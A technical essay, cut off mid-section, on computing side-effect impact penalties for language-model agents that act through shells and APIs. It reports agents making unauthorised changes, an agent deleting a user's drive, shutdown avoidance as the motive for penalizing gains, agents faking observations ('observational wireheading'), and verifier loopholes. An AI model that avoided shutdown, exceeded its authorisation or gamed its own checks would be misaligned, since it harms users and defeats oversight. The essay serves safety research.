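# Computing reachability and attainable-utility penalties for agents that act through text, shells and APIs

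## What the gridworld penalties compute and what they need

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change the world, or change what it can still do there. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties in the second half of the 2010s to discourage side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task does not require. Relative reachability, one of the two best-known versions, penalizes making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise be. The other, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changing how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. Both began in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which a program can list every situation, work out the result of every move and compare it with doing nothing. Agents built on large language models now run shell commands and call APIs (interfaces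 through which one program operates another) on machines that other people depend on. Applying the penalties to these agents requires finding a substitute for each quantity in the formulas.

### The side-effect problem

An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves any time. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance.

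Amodei and colleagues wanted a general remedy that did not depend on knowing which objects matter. They thought one might exist because side effects can be similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad whatever the robot's task. They also expected side effects to do harm on average, because the world may already reflect what people want and a disturbance moves it away from that. Where the world does not already reflect what people want, a penalty on change also discourages improvements.

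A flat ban on irreversible change would not work either, because some tasks require it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the objective, and points out that a robot can walk round a vase but has to break eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can handle both cases: if breaking something subtracts a fixed amount of reward, the agent will still break eggs when the omelette earns enough, and will leave the vase alone when going round it takes only a few extra steps.

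### The setting and the general form

Both penalties assume a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state describes the environment at one moment fully enough to predict what any action will do next. The agent sees the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to the next state, and it tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards.

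*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a suite of small gridworlds in which an agent moves left, right, up or down on a board of at most ten by ten squares. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and then the program resets the board. One board tests for side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nothing can retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes it to a spot from which the agent could push it back. The reward the agent sees depends only on speed and reaching the goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts points if the box is stuck in the corner.

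Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

$$r(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $r(s_t)$ is the task reward. The baseline $s'_t$ is the state that $s_t$ is compared with. One option is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference between $s_t$ and $s'_t$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of deviation.

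Relative reachability and AUP compute $d$ by comparing options, meaning what the agent could still bring about from each of the two states. The obvious alternative, counting the features on which the states differ, depends on how the designer describes the environment. Amodei and colleagues had already illustrated this problem with a spinning fan, which can be a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on the description.

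### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

In this expression $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and the maximum picks out the best policy for the trip. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the length of the trip does not matter, and in a world without chance $R$ is simply 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. With a smaller $\gamma_r$, distant states count as less reachable than near ones. The penalty is then

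$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For every state $s$ in the world, the formula takes how reachable $s$ would have been from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is now. It keeps the losses, drops the gains and averages over all states.

Relative reachability considers every state because the simpler measure, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which considers only the baseline, jumps to its maximum after any irreversible act. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is then no larger than for breaking one, which Krakovna calls the "what the hell effect". In the box puzzle, both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting position, so both receive the maximum penalty under the simpler measure. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with this measure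 pushed the box into the corner whatever the baseline, while agents with relative reachability or an attainable-utility penalty took the longer route.

A world with four states is small enough to compute the penalties by hand. An agent stands on the left or the right of a room, and a vase between the two positions is intact or broken. The agent can stay put, go round the vase to the other side, or walk straight through and break it. A broken vase can't be repaired. The agent starts on the left with the vase intact, and its task is to get to the right. It earns a reward of 1 for walking straight through and 0.9 for taking the longer way round. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

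The baseline here is staying put, with $\gamma_r = 1$. From the baseline the agent can reach all four states. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. The two intact states each add $1 - 0 = 1$ to the sum and the broken ones add nothing, so the penalty is $2/4 = 0.5$. Going round incurs no penalty because all four states remain reachable. Walking through therefore nets $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and going round nets 0.9, so the agent avoids breaking the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 0.2.

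In a world with many objects, the average levels off after the first few irreversible changes, which matters more for computers than for gridworlds. Suppose there are many vases, each either intact or broken, and none can be repaired. Breaking $k$ of them makes every state in which any of those $k$ is intact unreachable, which is a fraction $1 - 2^{-k}$ of all states. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The penalty for breaking a hundred is still larger than for breaking one, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but less than twice as large. On a disk full of irreplaceable files, losing the first file would likewise incur half the maximum penalty, whichever file it was. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, and left this to future work.

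### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of $n$ auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue and which serve only as measuring instruments. Each has its own reward function and a corresponding Q-function. The number $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent would collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best for goal $i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the action that stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

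$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

and the agent maximises

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Dividing by the scale cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards. Designers can also use the penalty for some mild action as the scale. Relative reachability is roughly the special case of the attainable-utility penalty in which each state has one auxiliary goal, to reach that state, and only losses count.

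AUP penalizes gains as well as losses because it takes the absolute value of each change in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being shut off, avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this.

Suppose the one auxiliary goal in the four-state room gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the agent on the left and the vase intact, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent stays put, its discounted return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it goes round the vase, it misses the first reward, then walks back and receives every later one, for a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it walks through the vase, its return is 0. The penalty is $|9 - 10| = 1$ for going round and $|0 - 10| = 10$ for walking through, and the scale is 10.

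| Move from the left, vase intact | Relative reachability, discount 1 | Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | AUP, penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1 |
| Walk through | 0.5 | 0.475 | 1 |

If the auxiliary goal had required the agent to be on the left but had no use for the vase, walking through the vase would have received the same penalty as going round it. AUP penalizes only changes that affect its auxiliary goals, so the choice of goals matters. Surprisingly, Turner and colleagues found that agents still behaved cautiously when the auxiliary rewards were drawn at random and contained no information about side effects. They used thirty goals by default, but five were enough. They explain that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary goals protects many others, including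 the one the designer should have specified.

In their five gridworlds, AUP with full look-ahead avoided the side effect every time, while relative reachability failed in two. They attributed the failures to the baseline and the losses-only rule, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with their own choices for both. But a random reward over a few dozen board positions is bound to involve the crate or the vase quite often. It is much less clear whether a random goal over the contents of a file server would involve anything people care about. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, applies AUP to larger simulated worlds, but not to file servers.

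### What the formulas presuppose

Written out, the two definitions need the following.

- A set of states that a program can enumerate. Relative reachability sums over all of them, and AUP's random goals assign a reward to each.
- A simulator that can run the world forward from a given state under actions the agent has not taken, including inaction.
- Value functions for goals other than the task: one reachability function per target state, or one Q-function per auxiliary goal.
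- A no-op that is available at every step and really does amount to doing nothing.
- A weight $\lambda$ that puts task reward and impact on one scale.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the first two. They note that they computed reachability between all pairs of states and used an environment simulator for the baseline, and that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Even in a gridworld, a ten-by-ten board with one agent and one movable box has up to $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ states and about 98 million ordered pairs. They proposed using a sample of representative states instead but did not test this.

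AUP only has to learn some Q-functions, not reachability between pairs of states, so Turner and colleagues argued that it should scale more smoothly. But their agents learned those functions over 6,000 episodes on a board that reset each time, and the version that passed every test also looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A version without the model compared actions one step at a time. It failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch did its real damage a step later than the comparison could detect. The penalty therefore needed the simulator to catch delayed effects.

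Krakovna and colleagues also used the experimental setup to choose the penalty weight. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each board and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, which already encodes which side effects are bad.

### How a language-model agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, often called a scaffold, that passes some of its output to tools. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives the task prompt and the history so far, then outputs a reasoning step, a tool call or a final answer. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the command and adds the result to the history, which the model receives on the next step. The agent gets all its information about the machine from the text in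 that history.

The natural formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only observations of the true state. *ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into the environment (databases, workspace files, tools) and the record of the interaction. The agent has the record, but side effects happen in the environment, where it sees only what it has inspected.

Current agents do make unauthorised changes, even when the request is harmless. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted every change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request concerned only one. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many came from ambiguous requests,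 where the agent should have asked first. Without those requests, the share among successful runs falls to 4.1%. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and it does not test any impact penalty. It does show that the problem of the box and the vase has a counterpart in ordinary office software.

### The shared server

The following case is invented, and its figures are illustrative. A company's server has a 1,000 GB disk with 940 GB in use, and the rest is filling at 4 GB an hour. At four in the afternoon an engineer asks an agent with shell access to free at least 100 GB. The disk holds

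- a build cache of 150 GB, intermediate files that the machine can regenerate in about two hours of computing;
- 400 GB of customer uploads, with one backup copy that a nightly job overwrites at two in the morning;
- a script that emails all 2,000 users and asks them to delete files they no longer need.

Deleting the cache meets the request but slows some builds. Deleting old uploads also meets it, and until two in the morning an administrator could restore most of them, except any that arrived since last night's backup. At two the backup job will copy the deletion too, and the uploads will be lost. The script frees no space by itself, but an agent might well run it, and nobody can unsend the emails it sends. An agent that measures success only by free disk space has no reason to prefer either deletion.

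Something close to this happened in November 2025, when Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a photographer's entire D: drive, according to OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025). TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the user had asked it to clear the project's cache. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the agent's explanation that the command had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. An agent's account of its own error is weak evidence about the cause, but the loss is not in doubt.

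The first obstacle to computing either formula for the server is listing its states. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, point out that the hidden state of a company workspace can include millions of files, plus service configurations and logs, far more than fits in a model's context. There are also too many possible states to enumerate. Three hundred files, each either present or deleted, already make about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, even ignoring their contents.

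The agent usually has no simulator either. Li and colleagues describe workspaces that cannot be copied because of privacy rules or their size. If several trial runs share the live system, a deletion in one removes the file for all the others. Both penalties compare two actions from the same starting point, and in such a workspace the agent cannot make that comparison by trying both.

Q-functions are missing for a different reason. The model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, which is a policy, not an estimate of how well the agent could do at some other goal. Training need not produce such estimates. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), for example, trains tool-using agents on a single reward at the end of each run. The gridworld method for learning a Q-function also takes a maximum over all actions at every step, which is easy with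 four moves and a no-op but infeasible when an action is any command the model can write. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that these actions consist mainly of natural-language tokens, whereas older reinforcement learning used a discrete set.

The agent has a no-op in the sense that it can end its turn without calling a tool, but the disk then fills up at about seven the next morning. In 2018, Krakovna listed this among the obstacles to using relative reachability in realistic environments, writing that no-ops are "not always available or meaningful".

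The remaining choice is the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. An instruction such as "Free at least 100 GB" doesn't come with a numerical reward, so somebody has to decide how much finishing the job is worth before choosing $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) modifies AUP by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and calibrating the weight during operation instead of fixing it beforehand.

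## What can stand in for the state of a computer system

Relative reachability and AUP both compare states, but an agent that works through a shell has only the text that its commands print. On a shared server, a disk-usage command shows how full the disk is, but not whether another program has a large file open. On Linux, deleting an open file removes its name but frees no space until the program closes it. A description good enough to predict the result of any command would have to cover open files, schedules, clocks, logs, memory and every remote service the server depends on.

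The agent can run more commands to look for these things, but other programs keep changing the machine while it looks. Even a success message is weak evidence of what happened. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a test that force-killed an agent's runtime, restarted it with its order of preferred service suppliers reversed, and counted duplicated effects. All 60 runs returned success, so the message could not show whether an operation had happened once or twice.

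*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports a similar ambiguity in old runs of AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated everyday apps through APIs. Of 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the identical request again. The database ended up with two requests in six of those runs, and in the other 23 the second call may never have taken effect.

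Any replacement for the state in the formulas will leave something out. The candidates are the agent's history of commands and outputs, snapshots of the machine, and lists of facts that a designer selects.

### The history of commands and outputs

The agent already has its history, so using it requires no access to anything hidden. In a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner defined AUP on histories, a year before the gridworld version. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, and the history is the sequence of all these pairs. An auxiliary goal is a utility function $u$ that scores a stretch of history. The agent's ability to achieve it is, in compact form,

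$$Q_u(h_{<t}\,a_t) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h_{t:t+m}) \;\big|\; h_{<t}\,a_t,\ \pi\,\big]$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$, $h_{t:t+m}$ is the stretch from step $t$ to step $t+m$, and $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the later actions. The agent's model of its environment supplies the expectation. To price one action in a plan, the agent compares what it could achieve after following the plan up to that action with what it could achieve after stopping just before it, waiting out the rest of the plan in both cases.

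Turner saw this as a way to avoid choosing a description of the world. He lists "representation-agnostic" among the measure's properties and objects that relative reachability needs "a sensible world state representation". Relative reachability can't use histories instead of states, because a history only grows. After any command, every history that continues differently is permanently unreachable. AUP avoids this problem because each $u$ mostly scores what comes after the action.

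But the goals now concern what the agent sees, which is a serious weakness in a shell. Suppose an auxiliary goal rewards seeing a customer's contract in a directory listing. After deleting the contract, the agent could still make the shell print the same text. Its best attainable score is unchanged, so the penalty for the deletion is zero. The post describes a related trick, "observational wireheading", in which the agent builds a device that displays whatever each auxiliary goal rewards. An agent with a shell doesn't need to build one, because the shell can already print any text. The post proposes penalizing steps that don't advance the agent's own goal, but that would not help here, because the attainable score stays the same as long as the agent could print the fake listing, even if it never does.

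A designer could tighten the goal to require running a checksum program on the contract and getting a particular value. Printing the value would no longer satisfy the goal, because the history also includes the command. An agent with enough privileges could still install a different program under the same name. The designer has also had to decide that this contract matters, which is the kind of decision that using the history was supposed to avoid.

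According to Turner's post, near-term agents will probably need utilities that relate to the things they should be careful with. Turner argues for random goals in the case of far more capable agents, whose prospects for almost any goal depend on a common stock of power and resources. A penalty based on random goals might register the loss of shell access but is unlikely to register the loss of one contract.

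### Snapshots compared by difference

A snapshot records part of the world state directly. A program saves the files or database tables before and after the agent acts and lists the differences. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades agents this way on 224 tasks involving company software. It runs replicas of the services in containers, checks that the expected changes happened, and flags any change that is not on the task's list of permitted changes. The nine models it evaluated scored between 38.0 and 88.1. This grading rule needs such a list for every task, whereas impact penalties were meant to work without one.

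The obvious replacement for the list is to penalize the size of the difference, but the result then depends heavily on the unit. Suppose the build cache on the server consists of 400,000 small files and the customer uploads include ten videos of 10 GB each. Deleting the videos frees the required 100 GB and changes only ten files, while deleting the cache changes 400,000, so an agent penalized for each changed file will delete the videos. Penalizing gigabytes instead gives a tie, provided the agent deletes no more of the cache than it needs to. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example of a chemical plant, where a penalty on the mass of waste can favour a reaction that releases mostly toxic waste over one whose waste is harmless.

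A list of differences also doesn't show which of them the agent could reverse. A snapshot can stand in for $s_t$ in the formulas, but the reachability terms need a separate estimate. The snapshot covers only what the program has permission to copy. On the server, that means the disk and perhaps a database, but not an outside payment company's records.

### The granularity problem

Comparing snapshots requires deciding how much detail to compare. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's uploaded contract and then restores it from last night's backup, with the original name and modification date. The bytes on the disk are different, because the file probably occupies other blocks and the system log has new lines. The metadata differ too, because Linux keeps a separate "change time" for each file that ordinary commands cannot set back. The contract's content is identical, which is presumably what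 the customer cares about.

The table below extends the comparison to other actions. It assumes that the server logs every command, and it ignores access times and the disk's normal growth.

| Action | Whole disk, byte by byte | Metadata of uploads | Content of uploads | Space used, to the nearest GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the uploads folder | differs | same | same | same |
| Delete the contract, then restore it | differs | differs | same | same |
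| Delete the contract | differs | differs | differs | same |
| Overwrite the contract with zeros | differs | differs | differs | same |
| Delete the build cache | differs | same | same | differs |

A comparison in full detail counts both looking at a folder and destroying a contract as changes. The coarsest comparison misses both ways of losing the contract and detects only the deletion of replaceable files. Comparing the content of the uploads gives sensible answers here, but only because somebody knew in advance to compare the uploads.

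The effect of too much detail on relative reachability is easy to work out. Suppose every step, including waiting, adds a line to a log that the agent can't edit, and that the line records the command. Cap the length of the log so that the number of states is finite. After any command, the log contains a line that it would not have contained if the agent had waited. Every state that the agent could have reached by waiting first is now unreachable, whatever the command was. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty becomes

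$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(s'_t)|}{|S|}$$

where $\text{Reach}(s'_t)$ is the set of states that the agent can reach from the baseline. The command does not appear on the right-hand side. Listing a folder and erasing it incur the same penalty, so the agent either waits forever or, if $\lambda$ is small enough to let it act, chooses among commands as though there were no penalty. Lindner and colleagues expect this same pair of outcomes in chaotic environments, where any action soon makes the world differ from the baseline in almost every detail.

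AUP with random goals has the opposite problem. If every fully detailed state has its own random reward, each command leads to a new set of states with newly drawn rewards, and the best reward in one large set is usually about as good as the best in another. All commands then get small penalties, which differ mostly by chance.

Counting the variables that an action affects does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observe in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that everything an agent does or refrains from doing physically affects all possible futures. Almost any command on a server changes the contents of memory and the timing of other programs. The count also depends on how much the agent knows. An agent with a crude model of the machine will predict that a command changes a few variables, while one with a detailed model will predict that it changes nearly all of them.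 A penalty tuned on the first agent could therefore fail to distinguish between actions when applied to the second. Lindner and colleagues add that a capable agent might benefit from revising its own features, and then its designers would no longer control the level of detail.

### Choosing the features in advance

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to group possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on a long list of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write $V_w$ for the values of these variables in world $w$, $X$ for the event that someone turns the AI on, and $\neg X$ for the event that nobody does. One version of their penalty is

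$$R = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

They leave out variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. On a server, the equivalent would be leaving out the agent's command log, which removes the worst part of the granularity problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein mainly emphasize the number of variables, although Lindner and colleagues reasonably read their proposal as a demand for a semantically meaningful description of the environment. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, and don't require precise definitions. The stock exchange variable could be whatever signal comes out of a particular wire, even in worlds with no stock exchange. The aim is to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes, which would disturb many of the variables at once.

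Monitoring a large number of files helps much less in detecting small damage. A program that monitored the content of a random 1% of the files on a server would detect the loss of 300 files about 95% of the time, but the loss of one contract only 1% of the time.

The maximum in the formula is also awkward here. If all the variables are predictable, a single certain change to any of them raises $R$ to 1, its highest possible value. If forty of them behave like independent coin flips, no exact combination has a probability above $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. $R$ then cannot exceed that, even if the agent is certain to delete every upload. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work, but they don't develop one.

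A designer can implement the semantic reading directly by choosing which typed facts to record. For example, the designer decides that bookings have a status and records "booking 12 = cancelled", ignoring the log line, the row's position on disk and the time of the update. The designer can also label each type of fact by whether another call could reverse it. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the office benchmark from the previous section, uses this kind of record, turning each successful write into an entry with the tool, the action, the object, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the workspace can see it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and a linked support ticket is in another tool. Four of the eleven models also commented on the ticket, and the record lists each of these unauthorized comments as a separate entry.

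The benchmark takes its entries from the agent's tool calls, so it catches writes that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of the world before and after would miss. This works because the tools offer only 18 write actions, each with a known meaning. A shell has no fixed set of write actions. One line that starts a cleanup script can delete a folder, edit a database and send mail, and the text of the command may reveal none of this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* leaves coding agents to future work and expects them to need entries extracted from file differences, with permissions tied to particular paths.

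### What state checks catch and miss in practice

Several recent audits show how well programs detect unrequested changes in benchmarks whose designers have full access to the data. The checks compare a run with what one task requires, so they do not test an impact penalty. They are still useful evidence about the change detection that a snapshot-based penalty would depend on.

Abrich took correct runs from two benchmarks, edited them by hand to do something wrong or extra, and ran the benchmarks' own checks on them. In AppWorld he repeated the last write in each of 48 tasks, and the checks passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of these the repeat added no further write, but in the other six it created a duplicate, such as a second payment request to the same coworker. The check looked up each new request by its receiver, so it counted two requests to one person as one. Adding a test for the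 number of records caught all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. But the repair was narrow, and one of 13 older agent runs that passed both versions had also started playing music, which nobody had asked for.

WorkArena, which tests agents on the business platform ServiceNow, had a check for extra changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the check ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field, even though the saved records contained the extra values. In a follow-up test, a version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra edit and accepted all 12 correct runs.

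By contrast, neither benchmark wrongly passed any run with missing work or wrong values. Abrich wrote his edits after reading the code of the checks, so his counts show that the gaps exist but not how common they are. He reports the same pattern in a study by Sun (2026), which altered the final snapshots of correct runs in three benchmarks. The official checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes.

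Abrich suggests comparing the whole end state with the expected one. This would have caught both of his gaps, but it again raises the question of how much detail to compare, since timestamps legitimately vary and some tasks have several acceptable outcomes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited the tools in four benchmarks, and its rule for comparing the whole state after a call produced two confirmed false positives. Its contract language could specify that a collection of records stays unchanged, but could not exempt a single record. The contract for a tool that cancels a reservation therefore could not require every other reservation to stay unchanged. It made a weaker claim about an unrelated collection instead, which leaves damage to other people's reservations unchecked.

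### Letting a language model choose

Nobody can write typed facts by hand for every server. A language model could choose which features matter, but the evidence from related tasks is not encouraging. On the shared server, a model would probably list the uploads and the backup and ignore the build cache, because its training text includes a great deal about what people keep and throw away. Abrich cites a test by Lù and colleagues (2026) in which language models judged recordings of computer use. The best model on side effects, GPT-5.5, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs labelled as having a bad side effect. This evidence is indirect, because the runs paired recordings with the instructions of related tasks, and the models had to spot side effects afterwards rather than choose what to monitor beforehand. Still, a model that often misses side effects in a recording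 may not be a good choice for predicting which ones to look for.

Mechanical extraction, by contrast, tends to list too many fields. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, an extractor found every state field that an annotator had named for 22 tool functions, but its lists were typically 1.7 times as long as the annotator's, and ten times as long in the worst case. Somebody still has to decide which of the extra fields are noise.

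Such decisions strongly affect the measurements. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recomputed its results under different rules about which writes to count. Accepting further changes to an object the user had mentioned lowered the share of runs with an unauthorized change from 15.2% to 13.3%, and counting only changes visible to outsiders lowered it to 7.6%. The ranking of the models stayed fairly similar. When three people judged 106 of the writes, they reached no clear majority on 28. They were judging permission, which depends on the request, and people may agree more readily on which files are valuable. Even so, there is no reason to expect a single correct list of features for a model to find.

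A list of features that a language model picks because people care about them is value-laden by the standard of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which calls a quantity value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably determine it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Using such a list therefore weakens the claim that impact penalties are neutral about values. Lindner and colleagues would not regard this as a loss, since they argue that a deviation measure needs some notion of value anyway.

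The penalty is still neutral in a weaker sense, because nobody has to say in advance which changes are bad. A list that includes "the content of customer uploads" covers deletion, encryption and accidental corruption without a rule for each, but the penalty also applies to repairing an upload that was already corrupt. If the agent writes the list, the penalty will probably miss any consequence that the agent overlooks when planning, and training against the penalty would reward the agent for leaving things out. A separate model could write the list before the task begins, which removes that incentive, but the penalty would still miss consequences that both models overlook.

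## Predicting what a command will do before it runs

A list of features such as "the content of customer uploads" specifies what to compare before and after an action. But to prevent the loss of an upload, a penalty needs the "after" values before the command runs. In a gridworld, the transition function gives these values. For a shell command, the scaffold could run the command in a copy of the machine, a language model could predict the result, or a designer could record in advance what each tool does. Researchers have built all three, mostly to make agents faster or to train them cheaply. They did not use these methods to compute impact penalties, so their results are relevant only to the prediction that a penalty would need.

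### Running the command in a copy

Some programs have a dry-run option. The file-copying tool rsync, for example, can list the changes it would make without making them. Such a preview takes very little computation, but the program's developers have to provide it, and `rm`, the standard Linux command for deleting files, has no such option. Databases allow similar previews of changes to their own contents. An agent can open a transaction, delete some rows, count the deleted rows and then cancel the transaction.

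A sandbox can preview the effects of programs that have no dry-run option. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that runs a command but captures its file writes instead of applying them. The program that controls the agent can inspect the captured changes, then commit or discard them. Starting the sandbox takes about 5 milliseconds, so it is practical to check every command this way.

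It makes sense to compute the penalty between the capture and the commit. The command has already run by then, so its effect on files is known, and the commit applies the same changes used to compute the penalty. Rerunning the command on the live machine would be less safe, since a script that deletes files older than thirty days, for example, might delete more of them the second time. The commit can still conflict with changes that other people have made to the same files since the capture.

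Capturing file writes misses changes in memory. An agent may work for hours inside a database shell or a design program that holds its data in memory and writes little to disk. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire running container, which is an isolated group of programs with its own files. The copy includes the processes, their memory, their files and the state of the network inside the container. It uses copy-on-write, which means the original and the copy share everything until one of them changes something, and the system then duplicates only the changed part. With a chip-design program, making a copy took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the program's state to files and loading it again. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores files and process memory within milliseconds. It handles the two together because a program with old memory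 and newer files could go on using a file that has disappeared.

The shared server's disk has 940 GB in use and 60 GB free, so a full copy would not fit, whereas a copy-on-write fork needs room only for what changes. But in a typical layered file system, deleting a file from the fork only hides it, because the original still uses the data. A disk-usage command in the fork would then report that the deletion had freed nothing. In a task about disk space, the preview would therefore list the lost files correctly but suggest that the task had failed.

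A fast fork does not make the command run faster or make later events happen sooner. A copy made at four in the afternoon will reach the two o'clock backup no sooner than the server will, unless somebody changes the copy's clock.

### Copies that can reach live services

Testing a command in a copy of the environment can still have real effects if the copy can reach live services. For example, if the agent tests the email script in a forked container with network access, the container has the same mail server password as the original, so the test sends 2,000 real emails.

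The nightly backup is more dangerous, because a fork of the whole server includes the backup job. Suppose the agent deletes the uploads in the fork, decides not to delete them on the real server, and leaves the fork running. At two in the morning the fork's job connects to the real backup store and overwrites the only backup of the uploads with a version that lacks them, so the live uploads no longer have a backup.

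Cutting off the network prevents this but makes the forecast unreliable. The email script fails to connect and stops, so the preview contains no emails, and a penalty based on the preview would be zero. Designers using Sandlock face this choice because it can allow or deny a network call by destination or type of web request, but cannot hold the call back and apply it later, as it does with a file write. However, it can report where a program tried to connect, so a penalty could count an attempt to reach the mail server as an unknown effect instead of no effect. This would also penalize harmless calls, such as fetching documentation, unless the designer exempted them.

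A stand-in for the service gives a better forecast. A fake mail server can accept all 2,000 messages and record them without delivering any. *Agent-Diff*, the benchmark of company software, relies on such replicas. But someone has to build each replica, and nobody outside a payment company can reproduce its internal rules. Some workspaces, such as those Li, Inan and colleagues describe, can't be copied.

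### Language world models

A language world model generates the text that the environment would probably return, so it needs no copy of the system. An early example is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024). *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes it as a language model that replaces real tools, so that an agent's risky actions can be seen without consequences. Also in 2024, Wang and colleagues tested language models as simulators of text games. According to the summary in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., 2026), off-the-shelf models were still unreliable at this.

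Zuo and colleagues then trained models specifically for simulation, on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment. They define the task as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

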